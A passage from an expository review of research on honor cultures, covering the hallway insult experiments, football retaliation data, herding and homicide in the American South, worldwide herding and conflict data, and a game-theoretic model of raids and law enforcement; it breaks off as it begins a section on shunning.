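Windzio and Baier found that pupils who endorsed honor norms were more often violent, as were pupils in classes where the norms were widespread. But a pupil's own views made less difference in those classes. In classes where the norms were weak, pupils who endorsed them much more than average were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be violent than pupils who endorsed them much less than average, while the gap was 5.8 points in classes where the norms were strong. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for school type, grades, violence by parents and willingness to take risks.

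Windzio and Baier interpret this as deterrence. The same theory predicts more violence in classes that mix honor-minded and peaceable pupils, because a bully there can more easily find a victim, but they found no such effect. They suggest that widespread honor already discourages pupils from testing one another. Still, that prediction was the more direct test of whether pupils look for weak targets, and it failed. The survey also did not ask who started a fight. In a class where many pupils hit back, peaceable pupils may get drawn into fights too, and this alone would make individual attitudes matter less.

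Windzio and Baier also analyzed boys and girls separately. With all the other factors included, the moderating effect was clear for girls but not statistically significant for boys, even though the norms are about how men should behave. Because they surveyed each pupil only once, they cannot show whether honor norms make pupils violent or violent pupils come to endorse the norms.

Deterrence did not make honor-minded classes peaceful. In a class with the strongest honor norms in the data, a typical pupil has a 27% predicted chance of having been violent. For deterrence to bring this back down to 16%, pupils and classes would both have to score 2.73 points above average, but the highest possible score on the questionnaire is only 1.96 points above average.

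### The bump in the hallway

Surveys record what people think about insults, so Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments to observe how people react when insulted. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan, whom the researchers counted as southern if they had lived in the South for at least six years. An experimenter sent each student down a long, narrow hallway to drop off a questionnaire. On the way back, a confederate (a man secretly working for the researchers) slammed a filing cabinet drawer shut, bumped the student with his shoulder, called him an "asshole" and went into another room. Students in the control group walked the same hallway undisturbed.

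The first experiment had 42 northerners and 41 southerners. Two observers, pretending to do homework in the hallway, rated how each insulted student reacted. Northerners looked more amused than southerners. Southerners looked somewhat angrier, but not significantly so. Afterward, students wrote an ending for a story in which a man at a party repeatedly makes passes at another man's fiancée. Three-quarters of the insulted southerners had the fiancé injure or threaten his rival, compared with a fifth of the southerners who were not insulted. The insult did not significantly change the northerners' endings.

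In the second experiment, the researchers took saliva from 111 northerners and 62 southerners before and after the bump, telling them it was to measure blood sugar. They tested it for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which they took as a sign of readiness for a contest. Both rose most in insulted southerners. The students also chose how strong an electric shock they would accept in a supposed test of toughness, which nobody had to go through. Southerners chose stronger shocks in public than in private, but insulted students did not choose stronger shocks than those who had not been insulted.

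In the third experiment, with 88 northerners and 60 southerners, a second confederate came around the corner toward the student as he continued down the hallway. This confederate was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds. Tables along the walls left room for only one of them to pass. The confederate kept to the middle and estimated how close the student got before giving way.

| Measure | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
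|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ending to the story | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which the student gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

After walking down the hallway, each student shook hands with another confederate, who rated insulted southerners as more domineering than uninsulted ones. The student then guessed what this man thought of him, and the most accurate guess won $100. Southerners who knew that the man had seen them take the insult expected him to consider them less manly, less brave and less tough. Northerners were hardly affected. The southerners' ratings of themselves did not change, so they thought they had lost what Pitt-Rivers called honor paid, the standing that other people grant. This result bears most directly on the idea of an insult as a public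 test.

Other results fit that idea less well. The researchers staged some insults with witnesses and some without, and students were about equally aggressive either way. If they were defending their reputations, witnesses should have mattered. Cohen and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to their setup, because the witnesses were strangers the students would never see again. Alternatively, a man who has learned to respond to every insult may not check who is watching. Insulted students also acted tough toward people who had not insulted them, which does not look like carefully aimed deterrence.

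The experiments also cannot separate two explanations of the regional difference. Southerners may have stricter rules about how to answer an insult, or the same word may offend them more because they grow up among politer people. Cohen and colleagues believe both are true. The hallway results give some support to the second. Uninsulted southerners stepped aside 33 inches earlier than uninsulted northerners, while insulted southerners came 21 inches closer than insulted northerners. So more than half of the regional difference in response to the insult comes from how courteous southerners were when unprovoked. Such courtesy makes sense where a careless remark can start a fight.

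### How much the experiments can bear

These experiments included few southerners, and most of what set them apart could have affected the results. They came from well-off families and had chosen to study in the North, where they were in a minority. Cohen and colleagues think this selection made the measured regional difference smaller than the real one. But being an outsider could also make a student more sensitive to an insult, so they called for a replication at a southern university, with northerners in the minority. They also broadened their definition of the South from one experiment to the next to find enough participants, and by the third it included Kansas, Colorado and Nevada.

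Cohen and colleagues list 27 measures in their appendix, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two of them would come out significant by luck alone. About seven supported the hypothesis, which is too many to attribute to luck if the measures were independent. But several of those seven were close to the threshold, and other measures showed no effect of the insult. Insulted southerners did not see more hostility in photographs of faces, complete more words in a violent way, expect ambiguous stories to end in a fight, or boast more on questionnaires about drinking and fast driving. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the insult mattered only in situations that involved honor and felt real.

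*Social Psychology Textbook audiT*, a 2019 blog post on Replication Index, disputes that conclusion. Finding an effect on one measure and none on another does not show that the two differ, and the researchers did not test most of those differences. The post also compares the 1996 statistics with a social psychology textbook that Nisbett co-wrote. The textbook says that insulted southerners usually showed a flash of anger, but none of the experiments found a significant difference in anger. According to the post, the hormone results were barely significant and only the hallway confrontation produced a statistically clear result.

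The hormone results look even weaker when insulted southerners are compared only with uninsulted southerners. The main test compared them with the other three groups combined. Insulted southerners' cortisol rose by 37 percentage points more than uninsulted southerners' did, but individual changes varied so much that the standard deviation was above 120 points in both groups. With 62 southerners in the whole experiment, a gap of 37 points could easily arise by chance. The hallway gap of 71 inches between insulted and uninsulted southerners is much harder to dismiss.

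The critic knew of no replication of the experiments by 2019, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since, though a small or unpublished one would be easy to miss. The apparent lack of replication after three decades is a reason for some caution about the result. The critic adds that even a solid result would not show that southerners are more willing to kill. Cohen and colleagues also warn against treating the hallway encounter as a direct model of homicide.

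### Measuring honor person by person

Cohen and colleagues inferred a student's norms from where he grew up. IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci asked participants about their norms directly in a later field experiment, *A Bumpy Train Ride* (2007). They studied 42 male passengers on a local train between Amsterdam and Rotterdam. As every second man boarded, a confederate bumped into him and said the Dutch equivalent of "Hey, watch it!" Two observers rated his emotions on a seven-point scale. Once seated, all the men completed nine items about honor, such as "My honor is my reputation".

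Among the 21 insulted men, those who scored high on honor looked angrier, with an estimated rating of 6.0 against 3.5 for low scorers. They also looked less fearful, less joyful and less resigned. The anger result is the most trustworthy, because the observers agreed well about anger but hardly at all about joy. The men answered the honor questions after the bump, but the insult apparently did not raise their scores, since insulted and uninsulted men scored about the same.

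The observers rated only the insulted men, so the same pattern would appear if honor-minded men simply look sterner. A second task, which everyone did, partly addresses this. Among honor-minded men shown photographs of faces, those the confederate had insulted saw more anger in the angry face than those he had left alone. In Michigan, the insult had not changed how students read faces.

IJzerman and colleagues link personal norms to emotional reactions to an insult, in a country that researchers do not usually call an honor culture. Their sample was even smaller than the Michigan samples, though, and they did not measure retaliation; the confederate had instructions to keep walking.

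### Fouls and payback

Professional football provides far more data on retaliation itself. In *Cross-cultural differences in retaliation*, Schläpfer (2024) analyzed 230,113 fouls from three seasons in nine men's leagues in Europe and the Americas. The players came from well over 100 countries but played under the same rules, with a referee to enforce them. Schläpfer counted a foul as retaliation if the player had been fouled by the same opponent earlier in the match. According to *Player Retaliation and Referee Sanctioning in Association Football*, a summary from Stanford's CDDRL, the share of fouls that players retaliated against ranged from 8% for Gabon to 31% for Iceland.

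Schläpfer measured how much a culture values revenge using a database of folklore motifs, such as animals avenging the death of their friends. Players from countries with more revenge motifs retaliated more often but did not commit more fouls overall. Motifs of violence in general did not predict retaliation. Readiness to pay back a wrong therefore seems to be distinct from readiness to hurt people, which fits the distinction honor cultures draw between a reliable man and a mad dog.

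An earlier football study, whose abstract Good Authority quotes, found that players from countries with a history of civil conflict received more yellow and red cards. The two findings can both be true, because referees give cards only for fouls they consider serious, and a country can suffer a civil war without having many stories about revenge.

The timing of retaliation is the best evidence that it is a signal. CDDRL reports that players retaliated at a steady or slightly rising rate for the first 30 minutes, then at a falling rate. A player who retaliates early has most of the match left to benefit from a tough reputation, just as an owner with many raids ahead of him gains more by fighting than one who faces his last. Anger alone would not explain this pattern well, and the halftime break did not make retaliation less likely, even though it gives players a chance to cool down.

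Retaliation may also decline because a player fouled in the 85th minute has only a few minutes to respond, and one who already has a yellow card risks being sent off. But a lack of time can't explain all of the decline, since victims usually retaliated quickly and the decline began around the half-hour mark. Schläpfer's definition also counts accidental fouls as retaliation, since a defender and the forward he marks may foul each other several times without any thought of revenge. This inflates the overall rate but would not by itself make players from revenge cultures appear to retaliate more.

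Schläpfer also found that players who suffered retaliation were less likely to foul the same opponent again, but only if they came from a revenge culture themselves. Retaliation seems to deter only people who understand it as a warning. A distinction that Fouka and Schläpfer draw may explain why. In some cultures, people earn a reputation by punishing those who wrong them, while in cultures of image scoring, their reputation depends on whether they have cooperated or cheated. Either mechanism can sustain cooperation within a group, but Fouka and Schläpfer's model predicts tension when people from the two kinds of culture meet. To a player used to image scoring, a retaliatory foul may look like just another foul.

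It is also possible that players from revenge cultures respond more to punishment of every kind. Yellow cards also discouraged repeat fouls more among these players than among others. Schläpfer found that a yellow card was about three times as effective as retaliation at preventing another foul, and that victims retaliated less when the referee had shown one.

The football data cover only fouls that referees called within a single match, so they leave out both grudges from the previous season and insults. At the 2006 World Cup, the French player Zinedine Zidane headbutted an opponent who had insulted him. Because the referee had not penalized the insult, the headbutt would not count as retaliation by Schläpfer's definition. If players from revenge cultures take verbal insults especially badly, as CDDRL suggests, the data probably understate how often they retaliate.

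## Herding and violence

The herding account starts from the claim that herds are easy to steal. If herders protect themselves with a reputation for violence, their societies should be more violent. Researchers have looked for this pattern in homicide records from the American South and in databases of armed conflict around the world. These sources cover killings rather than thefts, so the claim that herds are easy to steal still rests mostly on reasoning.

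### Why a herd is easier to take than a field

Cattle are easier to steal than grain. A thief can lead cattle away, but he has to carry grain, and he must first wait for it to ripen or find out where the farmer stores it. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, the revised version of their worldwide study, that herders, unlike people who raise pigs or chickens, take their animals out to natural pasture, which increases the risk of theft.

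A farmer who loses a harvest can sow his field again, but a herder who loses his cows also loses the calves they would have borne. Nisbett and Cohen wrote that herdsmen constantly face the possibility of "the loss of their entire wealth" (quoted in Henry, *Low-Status Compensation*, 2009).

How easily goods can be stolen could matter for honor because it changes how likely retaliation must be to deter a raider. If a raider gains 10 from stolen cattle and a fight lowers his payoff by 25, he stays away only if he puts the chance of retaliation above 40%. If grain is so laborious to steal that it is worth only 2 to him, he stays away once the chance is above 8%. A few hot-tempered men could therefore protect a farming village, while herders would need many more.

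Herders and farmers differ only in degree in their exposure to theft, since farmers also own things a thief can carry or lead away, such as stored grain and plow oxen. A herder can also move his animals away from danger, which nobody can do with a field. Henry notes how easily drought and disease destroy herds, and a reputation for revenge protects against neither.

### Killings in the American South

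Nisbett and Cohen's evidence depends on separating killings among acquaintances from killings committed during another felony, such as a robbery. Nisbett told The University Record that he and his assistants had compared 101 mostly white towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people. After they allowed for poverty, killings among acquaintances were three times as common in southern towns as in northern ones. In towns of 50,000 to 200,000 people, they were twice as common. Felony killings were equally common in both regions. Cohen reports the same pattern for the South and West together, where the overall homicide rate was up to four times the North's, depending on the size of the places compared.

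If southerners were simply more violent, or if more guns made every crime deadlier, southern robberies should also have ended in more deaths, but they did not. Opinion surveys suggest that southerners were more accepting of violence only in some situations. They were no more likely than northerners to say that police should be able to beat suspects, but 36% of southerners said a man could kill to defend his home, compared with 18% of northerners.

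The evidence linking herding to violence comes from a comparison within the South. *Violence and U.S. Regional Culture* (Nisbett, 1993) reported that white homicide was highest in rural counties and small towns, especially where farming centered on livestock. The paper classed counties as herding country if their average slope was at least 8% or they received less than 24 inches of rain a year, and flatter, wetter counties as farming country. White people committed more murders per head in the hilly or dry counties.

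This method identifies places better suited to herding than to growing crops, whether or not people kept herds there. In the southeastern states, the hilly counties follow the Appalachian Mountains, which differ from the coastal plain in many ways besides livestock, including coal mining.

### The dispute over the counties

Chu, Loftin and Rivera (2000), in *Herding and Homicide*, challenged this county evidence. Any such comparison is difficult partly because killings are rare and rural counties are small. Wang and O'Brien (2005), in *Constructing Geographic Areas for Analysis of Homicide in Small Populations*, warn that small data errors can badly distort homicide rates in such places, and they describe ways of merging areas until the population is large enough. In a county with 1,000 young white men, one killing in four years gives an annual rate of 25 per 100,000, which is very high.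 If the police report of that killing is missing, the recorded rate is zero.

The same difficulty affects a more ambitious test by Cohen, who reasoned that where custom approves of violence to defend honor, close-knit communities should produce more of it, because neighbors there can best enforce the custom. He calculated rates of argument-related killing by white men aged 15 to 39 from 1980 to 1983. In the South and West, these killings were more common in counties where people seldom moved house. In the North, they were slightly less common in such counties, but that difference could easily have been chance.

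Rivera, Chu and Loftin (2002) reanalyzed Cohen's study in *Do Strong Communities Increase Homicide?*. A further reanalysis in 2003, covering 3,102 counties, found little association of any kind between stable communities and killings by white men in any region. Police records had missed so many killings that a very large number of counties had a rate of zero, and a few small counties with extreme rates dominated the results. The critics concluded that the theory was unconfirmed, not that it was wrong.

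Henry repeated the original comparison of herding and farming counties using killings from 1976 to 2002 in southern counties that were at least 90% white. Among the 107 rural counties, hilly or dry land had no statistically significant link with murder. The link became significant when urban counties were included, bringing the total to 280. White people in hilly or dry counties committed about 101 murders per 100,000 inhabitants over the 27 years, against about 50 in the moist plains. The correlation was nearly the same in both samples, 0.14 and 0.16, so the rural result may have missed significance only because there were fewer counties. But even a correlation of 0.16 means that land type accounts for less than 3% of the variation in murder rates.

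When Henry then controlled for income inequality in each county, the link between land and murder fell by half and was no longer significant, while the link between inequality and murder was strong. In Henry's explanation, herding tends to produce unequal societies, and inequality leaves many people with little standing, who react violently to insults because their sense of worth is already under threat. Herding would still matter, but through humiliation rather than theft.

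Inequality made little difference in Nisbett and Cohen's analysis, which also controlled for poverty. Henry objects that their poverty index measured much the same thing as inequality and so hid inequality's effect. But his inequality figures date from 1990, so they cannot show that herding made these counties unequal. His explanation has the advantage of also covering honor in street gangs and prisons, which is hard to trace to herding.

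A 2009 study gave better evidence for the herding claim because it used farm records from 1850, which show how people lived more reliably than the slope of the land does. It covered 497 counties and clusters of counties in twelve southern states. In modern times, white men committed fewer argument-related killings where farms had once depended more on crops. Scots-Irish settlement was also associated with more such killings in places that once had many cattle and pigs.

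Comparisons between countries have given mixed results. In Henry's sample of 92 countries, murder rates were higher where more of the land was pasture (a correlation of 0.28), but they correlated more strongly with inequality (0.50). Pasture is a crude measure of herding, since a country like Australia can have a lot of it and few people who live by herding. Another comparison, in 2013, found little support for any link between herding and homicide.

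### Other explanations of southern violence

Nisbett and Cohen considered older explanations for the South's violence, according to a review of their book in the magazine Reason. They thought heat was an unlikely cause because the cooler uplands had higher homicide rates than the rest of the South, and slavery was unlikely because the rates were highest where there had been little of it. They could not rule out poverty, but the South remained more violent after they allowed for it. Their dismissal of slavery now looks too quick, because the team that used the 1850 records also found that white men today kill more often in places that depended more on slavery then.

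*Social Capital and Homicide*, a 2001 article in the journal Social Forces, instead attributes more than two-thirds of the South's higher homicide rate to a shortage of social capital, roughly the trust and shared activities that help a community work together. This appears to conflict with Cohen's expectation that close communities in the South would have more killings over honor. Both could be right if low social capital raised homicide generally while close communities encouraged one kind of killing, but Cohen's county data are weak, so there is little reason to insist on this explanation. Low social capital could also result from honor norms, since people who expect a violent answer to every slight may keep their distance.

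The historian Randolph Roth emphasizes politics. According to *A History of Violence*, Reason's review of his 2009 book, he traces changes in the American murder rate to political instability, a government losing its legitimacy, outcast and oppressed groups losing their sense of belonging, and people losing faith in the social hierarchy. In *American Homicide*, an essay about the book, Roth (2010) describes one test. He predicted that the homicide rate in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley would hold steady or fall during the American Revolution because the area stayed under stable patriot control throughout. Records in local archives confirmed the prediction.

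Roth's history creates a problem for the herding account. The Scottish and Irish settlers to whom Nisbett traces southern violence arrived in the eighteenth century. If they brought a culture of honor to the hills, homicide rates there should have been high soon afterward. But Ohio State University's summary of Roth's book, *American Homicide*, describes rates in the mountain South as extremely low in the early nineteenth century, while rates in the slaveholding South were rising. Rates then soared across the country between the late 1840s and the mid-1870s.

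A defender of the herding account could reply that fear of retaliation kept the peace until Roth's political upheavals disturbed it, and that honor norms then made quarrels deadly. But this reply weakens the claim that herding made the hills violent, because it needs a second cause to explain when the violence came. Roth's causes are hard to measure, since three of the four concern what people felt about their government or society. He calls his account a hypothesis and invites others to test it.

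Some of what makes southerners more likely to die violently seems to move with them. Larsen, Lenz and Mikkelborg (2025), in *Migration and the Persistence of Violence*, studied millions of Americans who had moved between states. People born in historically dangerous states were more likely to be killed wherever they went, even compared with migrants from safer states living in the same county. Present-day poverty or policing in that county cannot explain this gap. A culture of honor could, but so could any other habit or disadvantage that people bring with them.

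### A worldwide measure of herding

Cao and colleagues measured herding by how people made their living instead of by land type. They used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that records how ethnic groups lived before industrialization. If a group's main animal was one that people herd, such as cattle, sheep, horses or camels, its score was the share of its living that came from animals. Otherwise, its score was zero. A group that got 40% of its living from animals would score 40% if it mainly kept cattle and zero if it mainly kept pigs. Across 1,127 groups, the average score was 14%, and about one group in twenty depended on herding for more than half of its living.

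The researchers connected these groups with modern violence by finding which of more than 7,000 languages people speak at the location of each conflict, then matching that language to a group in the Atlas. They therefore link a conflict in a Portuguese-speaking part of Brazil to the descendants of Portuguese farmers and herders. This accounts for large migrations, but it also assigns Portuguese ancestry to Brazilians whose ancestors came from Africa or were indigenous to Brazil. The researchers consider the method most reliable in places such as Africa, where language and ethnicity usually coincide and people have moved less.

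The worldwide evidence also cannot settle the dispute over the American South, because the method matches people to their ancestors by language. White people in Tennessee and Vermont mostly speak English, so the method gives them the same herding ancestry.

The conflict data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records events in which an organized armed group killed at least one person. An event counts only if the two sides killed at least 25 people in some calendar year, so quarrels between individuals do not appear. Cao and colleagues used events from 1989 to 2016 and left out wars between states, because governments choose where to fight those for strategic reasons. About three-quarters of the events in the database involved government forces.

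Cao and colleagues compared language groups within the same country, so that differences in national wealth or government could not produce the result. A group one standard deviation higher on the herding scale had about a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict, which they put at about 0.13 of an event per group over the whole period. For a group that already has many events, the same difference in herding means roughly 15% more, because they compressed the counts to stop the most violent places from dominating. The link was slightly stronger in Africa, where another database also records smaller clashes.

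Most of these events are small. The typical clash involving government forces killed two people, and 82% of such clashes lasted a single day. A farmer's son killing a policeman in revenge for a beating can fall in the same category as a civil war battle. Cao and colleagues argue that small incidents matter because they can escalate. They may also be more informative than battles for a theory about personal revenge. But a conflict's location shows only where people fought, so if soldiers from the capital attack a herding district, the database records more conflict among herders, whoever started it.

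Some other difference between herding peoples and the rest could explain the link, since peoples aren't assigned to herding at random. Cao and colleagues controlled for population density, rugged terrain, ethnic divisions, political exclusion, religion and many other factors, and the result barely changed. They estimate that unmeasured factors would have to matter four or five times as much as the measured ones to erase it. That calculation assumes the unmeasured factors resemble the measured ones, which nobody can check.

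It is also possible that violent peoples took up herding, perhaps because they could keep animals that others would lose. Cao and colleagues considered this unlikely in the 2022 version of their paper because, they argued, ecology determines the vast majority of the variation in herding. But in the 2025 version, the correlation between herding and suitable land is 0.59, so land accounts for only about a third of the variation. They no longer make that argument, and they call their evidence correlational.

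### Violence after a first attack

Cao and colleagues found that language groups descended from herders saw much more violence than other groups if they had seen a conflict in the previous year, but were no more likely than others to see violence if they had not.

A difference of this kind can produce more violence overall without making an outbreak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a farming people and a herding people each have a 5% chance of conflict after a peaceful year. After a violent year, the chance of another violent year is 40% for the farmers and 60% for the herders. In the long run, the farmers will have conflict in about one year in thirteen and the herders in about one year in nine.

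When the researchers looked at shorter intervals, they found that herding made the most difference in the first ten days after an event, and that its effect had almost disappeared after about 40 days. Ethnographers report that herders retaliate quickly so that their enemies know which wrong they are answering. Feuds can still last a long time, because each new attack can prompt another quick retaliation. Descendants of herders also had more conflicts that lasted longer than the median of three months.

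An army campaign can also produce a cluster of attacks without anyone seeking revenge. But campaigns could explain the whole pattern only if they lasted longer in herding areas and were no more likely to begin there. Cao and colleagues make a similar argument about unmeasured causes in general. Poor local government, for example, would have to prolong violence without changing the risk of a first attack. Such a cause is possible, but this requirement rules out many of the simplest alternative explanations.

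In the raid game, nobody attacks a known avenger, so nobody ever has to take revenge. Cao and colleagues suggest that real attacks happen because someone misunderstands a threat, or because a leader gains from starting a fight that will hurt his people. This explains why first attacks happen, but it does not show that a reputation for revenge prevents any. If it did, and herders were otherwise no more tempting to attack than farmers, herders should suffer fewer first attacks, but they suffer about the same number. Herds may attract more raiders, with fear of revenge keeping the extra ones away, but the figures would look the same if herds attracted no extra raiders and revenge deterred nobody.

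The database omits cattle raids in which no one is killed, which makes this harder to judge. If the owners later kill a raider in revenge, that killing appears as the first attack.

Some herders clash with farmers for reasons unrelated to honor. When the rains fail, herders who migrate with the seasons may reach farmland before the harvest, and their animals trample the crops. Cao and colleagues found that the link between herding and conflict also held for herding peoples who do not migrate, although it was no longer statistically significant for clashes with government forces worldwide. The link also held outside the growing season, when there are no crops to trample.

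### Revenge in reports, surveys and folktales

The timing of attacks suggests revenge but does not establish the motive, so Cao and colleagues searched written descriptions of nearly 130,000 African conflict events for words such as "retaliation". In one event, soldiers killed a young man for looting in Akot, and his group then killed six policemen and four soldiers. Only 1,973 descriptions, about 1.5%, mentioned revenge, though many were too brief to include any motive. Peoples with more herding in their past were much more likely to have had at least one conflict with a revenge motive, but not clearly more likely to have had only other kinds of conflict.

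This comparison favors the honor account more than it should. Herding peoples have more recorded events, so they have more chances to have at least one that mentions revenge. Comparing individual events avoids this problem. Descriptions that mentioned herders were more likely to mention revenge, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the description and where it came from. This result could still be biased if reporters expect herders to be vengeful and describe their fights accordingly.

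Cao and colleagues looked for the same attitudes in surveys, folktales and ethnographies. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in herding.

| What the researchers measured | Sample | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict events worldwide | about 7,000 language groups | 0.10 |
| Conflict events in Africa | about 2,300 language groups | 0.11–0.14 |
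| Willingness to punish or take revenge | about 74,000 people in 75 countries | 0.07 |
| Violence and revenge in folktales | about 1,100 ethnic groups | 0.12–0.17 |
| Acceptance of violence | 60 societies | 0.13–0.26 |

The survey asked people how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and to take revenge for a serious injustice even if they lost by it. Descendants of herders scored higher on all three. However, the link was weakest for revenge, the question closest to a culture of honor, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers allowed more strictly for similarities among people in the same country. The link was about as strong for punishing wrongs against others as for punishing wrongs against oneself, which looks more like a general readiness to punish than a concern for one's own reputation. The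 survey recorded only where people lived, so each person was given their district's average herding score.

Folktales help show whether ideas about revenge came before the conflicts in the database, because most of the tales are older. Earlier wars could still have put revenge into them. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin cataloged 2,564 recurring story elements, and Cao and colleagues counted how often a people's tales included ideas related to violence or revenge. The words they started from included "strength" and "guard", which can appear in a tale that has nothing to do with honor. But the result was similar when they classified each story element by its content instead of by single words.

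Of this evidence, only the data on the 60 societies deal directly with what people thought was right. For each type of victim, ethnographers had recorded whether the society disapproved of, tolerated, accepted or valued violence. Societies that depended more on herding were more accepting of violence against other societies and against members of their own society outside the local community. For violence within the local community, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

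The idea that herding mainly teaches people to fight strangers fits cattle raids and armed conflict better than it fits the killings Nisbett and Cohen set out to explain, which were mostly between people who knew each other. A southern town of 30,000 is much larger than a herders' camp, so a man there may treat an acquaintance as an outsider. But the idea does not yet explain why two regulars at the same bar would kill each other over an insult.

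## Weak enforcement as cause, condition or consequence

The herding account's second claim is that owners protect themselves where no authority protects them. Jin and colleagues give the usual summary, that honor tends to emerge in harsh, competitive settings with historically weak institutions. This doesn't settle how weak enforcement and honor are connected. Weak enforcement could be a cause, so that any people without courts or police will develop honor norms. It could be a condition that lets honor norms spread if other things favor them too. Or it could be a consequence, because people who avenge wrongs themselves may see little need for courts.

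### An authority in the raid game

Suppose an authority steps in after a raid with probability *e*, the level of enforcement, and that it returns the goods to the owner and fines the raider 5. A raider who robs a yielder then gains 10 with probability 1 − *e* and loses 5 with probability *e*. His expected gain is 10 − 15*e*, or 2.5 if the authority acts half the time.

A yielder now loses 5 per raid on average. An avenger loses those 5 and another 4 from fighting, because he retaliates whether or not the authority acts. When avengers are rare, only the raiders who recognize one leave him alone, so he loses 9(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the yielder's 5 when *q*, the probability of recognition, is above 0.44. The threshold was 0.29 without an authority. It rises because the authority halves the loss that a reputation for retaliating would prevent, while the loss from fighting is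 still 4.

Most authorities also punish revenge. If the authority in this example fines an avenger 12 whenever it steps in, he loses another 6 per raid on average. His loss becomes 15(1 − *q*), so he does better than a yielder only if recognition, *q*, is above 0.67.

Once enforcement exceeds 0.67, a raider expects to lose even by robbing a yielder, so raiding stops and it no longer matters who would have fought back. If avengers sometimes attack the wrong person, they then do worse than yielders and become less common.

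| Enforcement | Raider's expected gain from a yielder | Recognition a rare avenger needs | The same, if the authority fines revenge 12 | Share of avengers that deters a raider who cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 4% |
| Above 0.67 | A loss | – | – | – |

The last column suggests that more law does not always mean less honor. Because a raider expects only 2.5 from a yielder, 10% avengers are enough to deter him, where it used to take 40%. A moderately effective authority therefore makes it harder for a few avengers to spread but easier for a sizable group of them to take over.

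But such a group gains less from its reputation. With enforcement at 0.5, a yielder among avengers loses only 5*q*, half as much as before. If mistaken attacks lower an avenger's payoff by 3, avengers who are already common need recognition above 0.6 to persist, compared with 0.3 without an authority.

The thresholds also depend on the avenger's refusal to let the authority act for him. Suppose he instead retaliates only when the authority fails. With enforcement at 0.5, he loses 14 in half the raids and nothing in the others, an average of 7 against the yielder's 5. He does better than the yielder when recognition is above 0.29, the same threshold as without law. Raiders who know him still keep away, since they expect to lose 10. A society could therefore stay ready to retaliate when the law fails, and partial enforcement would not discourage that readiness. Honor cultures tend to rule this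 out by treating an appeal to the law as shameful, so law enforcement weakens honor more than it otherwise would.

### Blood revenge and the courts

The simulation by Nowak and colleagues tied honor to unreliable policing. The broadest evidence on real societies comes from a study of 192 societies by the psychologists Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton. According to Broadstreet, they found a strong correlation between blood revenge and the absence of an institutionalized justice system.

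Ericksen and Horton also found that kin groups took vengeance in 90% of the societies they studied. If that figure covers all 192, only about 19 societies lacked the custom, so the comparison depends on a small group unless the researchers also graded how common revenge was. The figure does suggest that people without courts usually have some form of vengeance, whether or not they keep herds. But blood revenge is a broader category than a culture of honor, since a family may feel bound to avenge a murdered brother without thinking less of a man who ignores an insult.

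Revenge was rare and selective in nineteenth-century Corsica. Gould, in *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display* (2000), found that when families avenged a murder, the killer had usually acted with others or had hurt someone outside the dispute. Revenge seldom reached beyond the nuclear family, and when it did, the avengers were correspondingly distant relatives of the victim. Avengers chose their targets for specific acts of solidarity with the killer, not simply for being his kin.

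Gould concludes that families adjusted their revenge to show that they were as united as the offender's side. On this view, a lone killer in a private quarrel posed little threat to the victim's family as a group, and the family could leave him alone without looking weak, but a cousin who had helped him did pose such a threat.

Nineteenth-century Corsica was not peaceful, so the rarity of revenge there is weak evidence that the threat of it kept the peace. Wilson (2019), in *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica*, counts at least 65 feuds over the century. Between 1826 and 1831, crimes against the person were nine times as common there as in the rest of France, and by about 1890 the homicide rate was four or five times that of the Seine, the department with the next highest rate. If fear of revenge deterred anything, it probably kept families from joining in one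 another's quarrels, since individuals went on killing one another at a high rate.

Corsica also had French courts during its feuds, so Gould's court records cannot show what Corsicans would have done without a legal authority. They do show that a family without a prompt legal remedy need not strike back automatically, unlike the avenger in the raid game.

Laws can also encourage honor violence by excusing it. In *Making Sense of Honor Killings*, Aksoy and Szekely (2025) analyzed data on about 26,000 people in 24 countries and found stronger honor norms where the law was lenient toward honor killings. In the raid game, such leniency corresponds to a small fine for revenge, with no change in how well the authority protects owners. Aksoy and Szekely study violence within families, so we can infer little from their result about whether herders need police. They also argue that honor killings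 are most frequent where people contest the norms, not where the norms are strictest.

### Hardship and crime in 57 countries

If people learn to approve of violence because they are poorly protected, those who feel least protected should approve of it most. Uysal and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *A Socio-Ecological and Multilevel Approach to the Role of Honour Cultures* (2026), using World Values Survey answers from 73,838 people in 57 countries. People who had experienced economic insecurity or witnessed crime were more inclined to justify violence.

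The researchers then compared countries by three conditions that theorists regard as the roots of honor: low income, unequal distribution of resources and weak rule of law. A person's own experience was linked to justifying violence in rich, more equal countries with strong rule of law, but the link was negligible where the three conditions were pronounced.

This fits poorly with the idea that each person decides from his own exposure to crime whether he needs to be violent, since the link should then be at least as strong where the police are least likely to help. One might expect it if violence followed a shared norm, which people learn from those around them whether or not they have been robbed. Windzio and Baier found something similar in German schools, where a pupil's own view of honor made less difference to his violence in classes that widely endorsed honor.

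Uysal and colleagues discuss social comparison, cultural fit and cultural backlash as other possible explanations. Social comparison would mean that hardship is more galling in a country where most people are comfortable. The survey also cannot isolate policing, because the researchers combined it with income and inequality, and poor countries often have weak courts too. In addition, a person can justify violence without believing that a man must answer an insult. The study therefore supports a connection between a country's circumstances and its attitudes to violence, but it does not show that weak enforcement produces a culture of honor.

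### Order without retaliation

The strongest objection to the second claim is that people without police can shun cheats instead of fighting them. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) compares shunning with a culture of honor in a single model.

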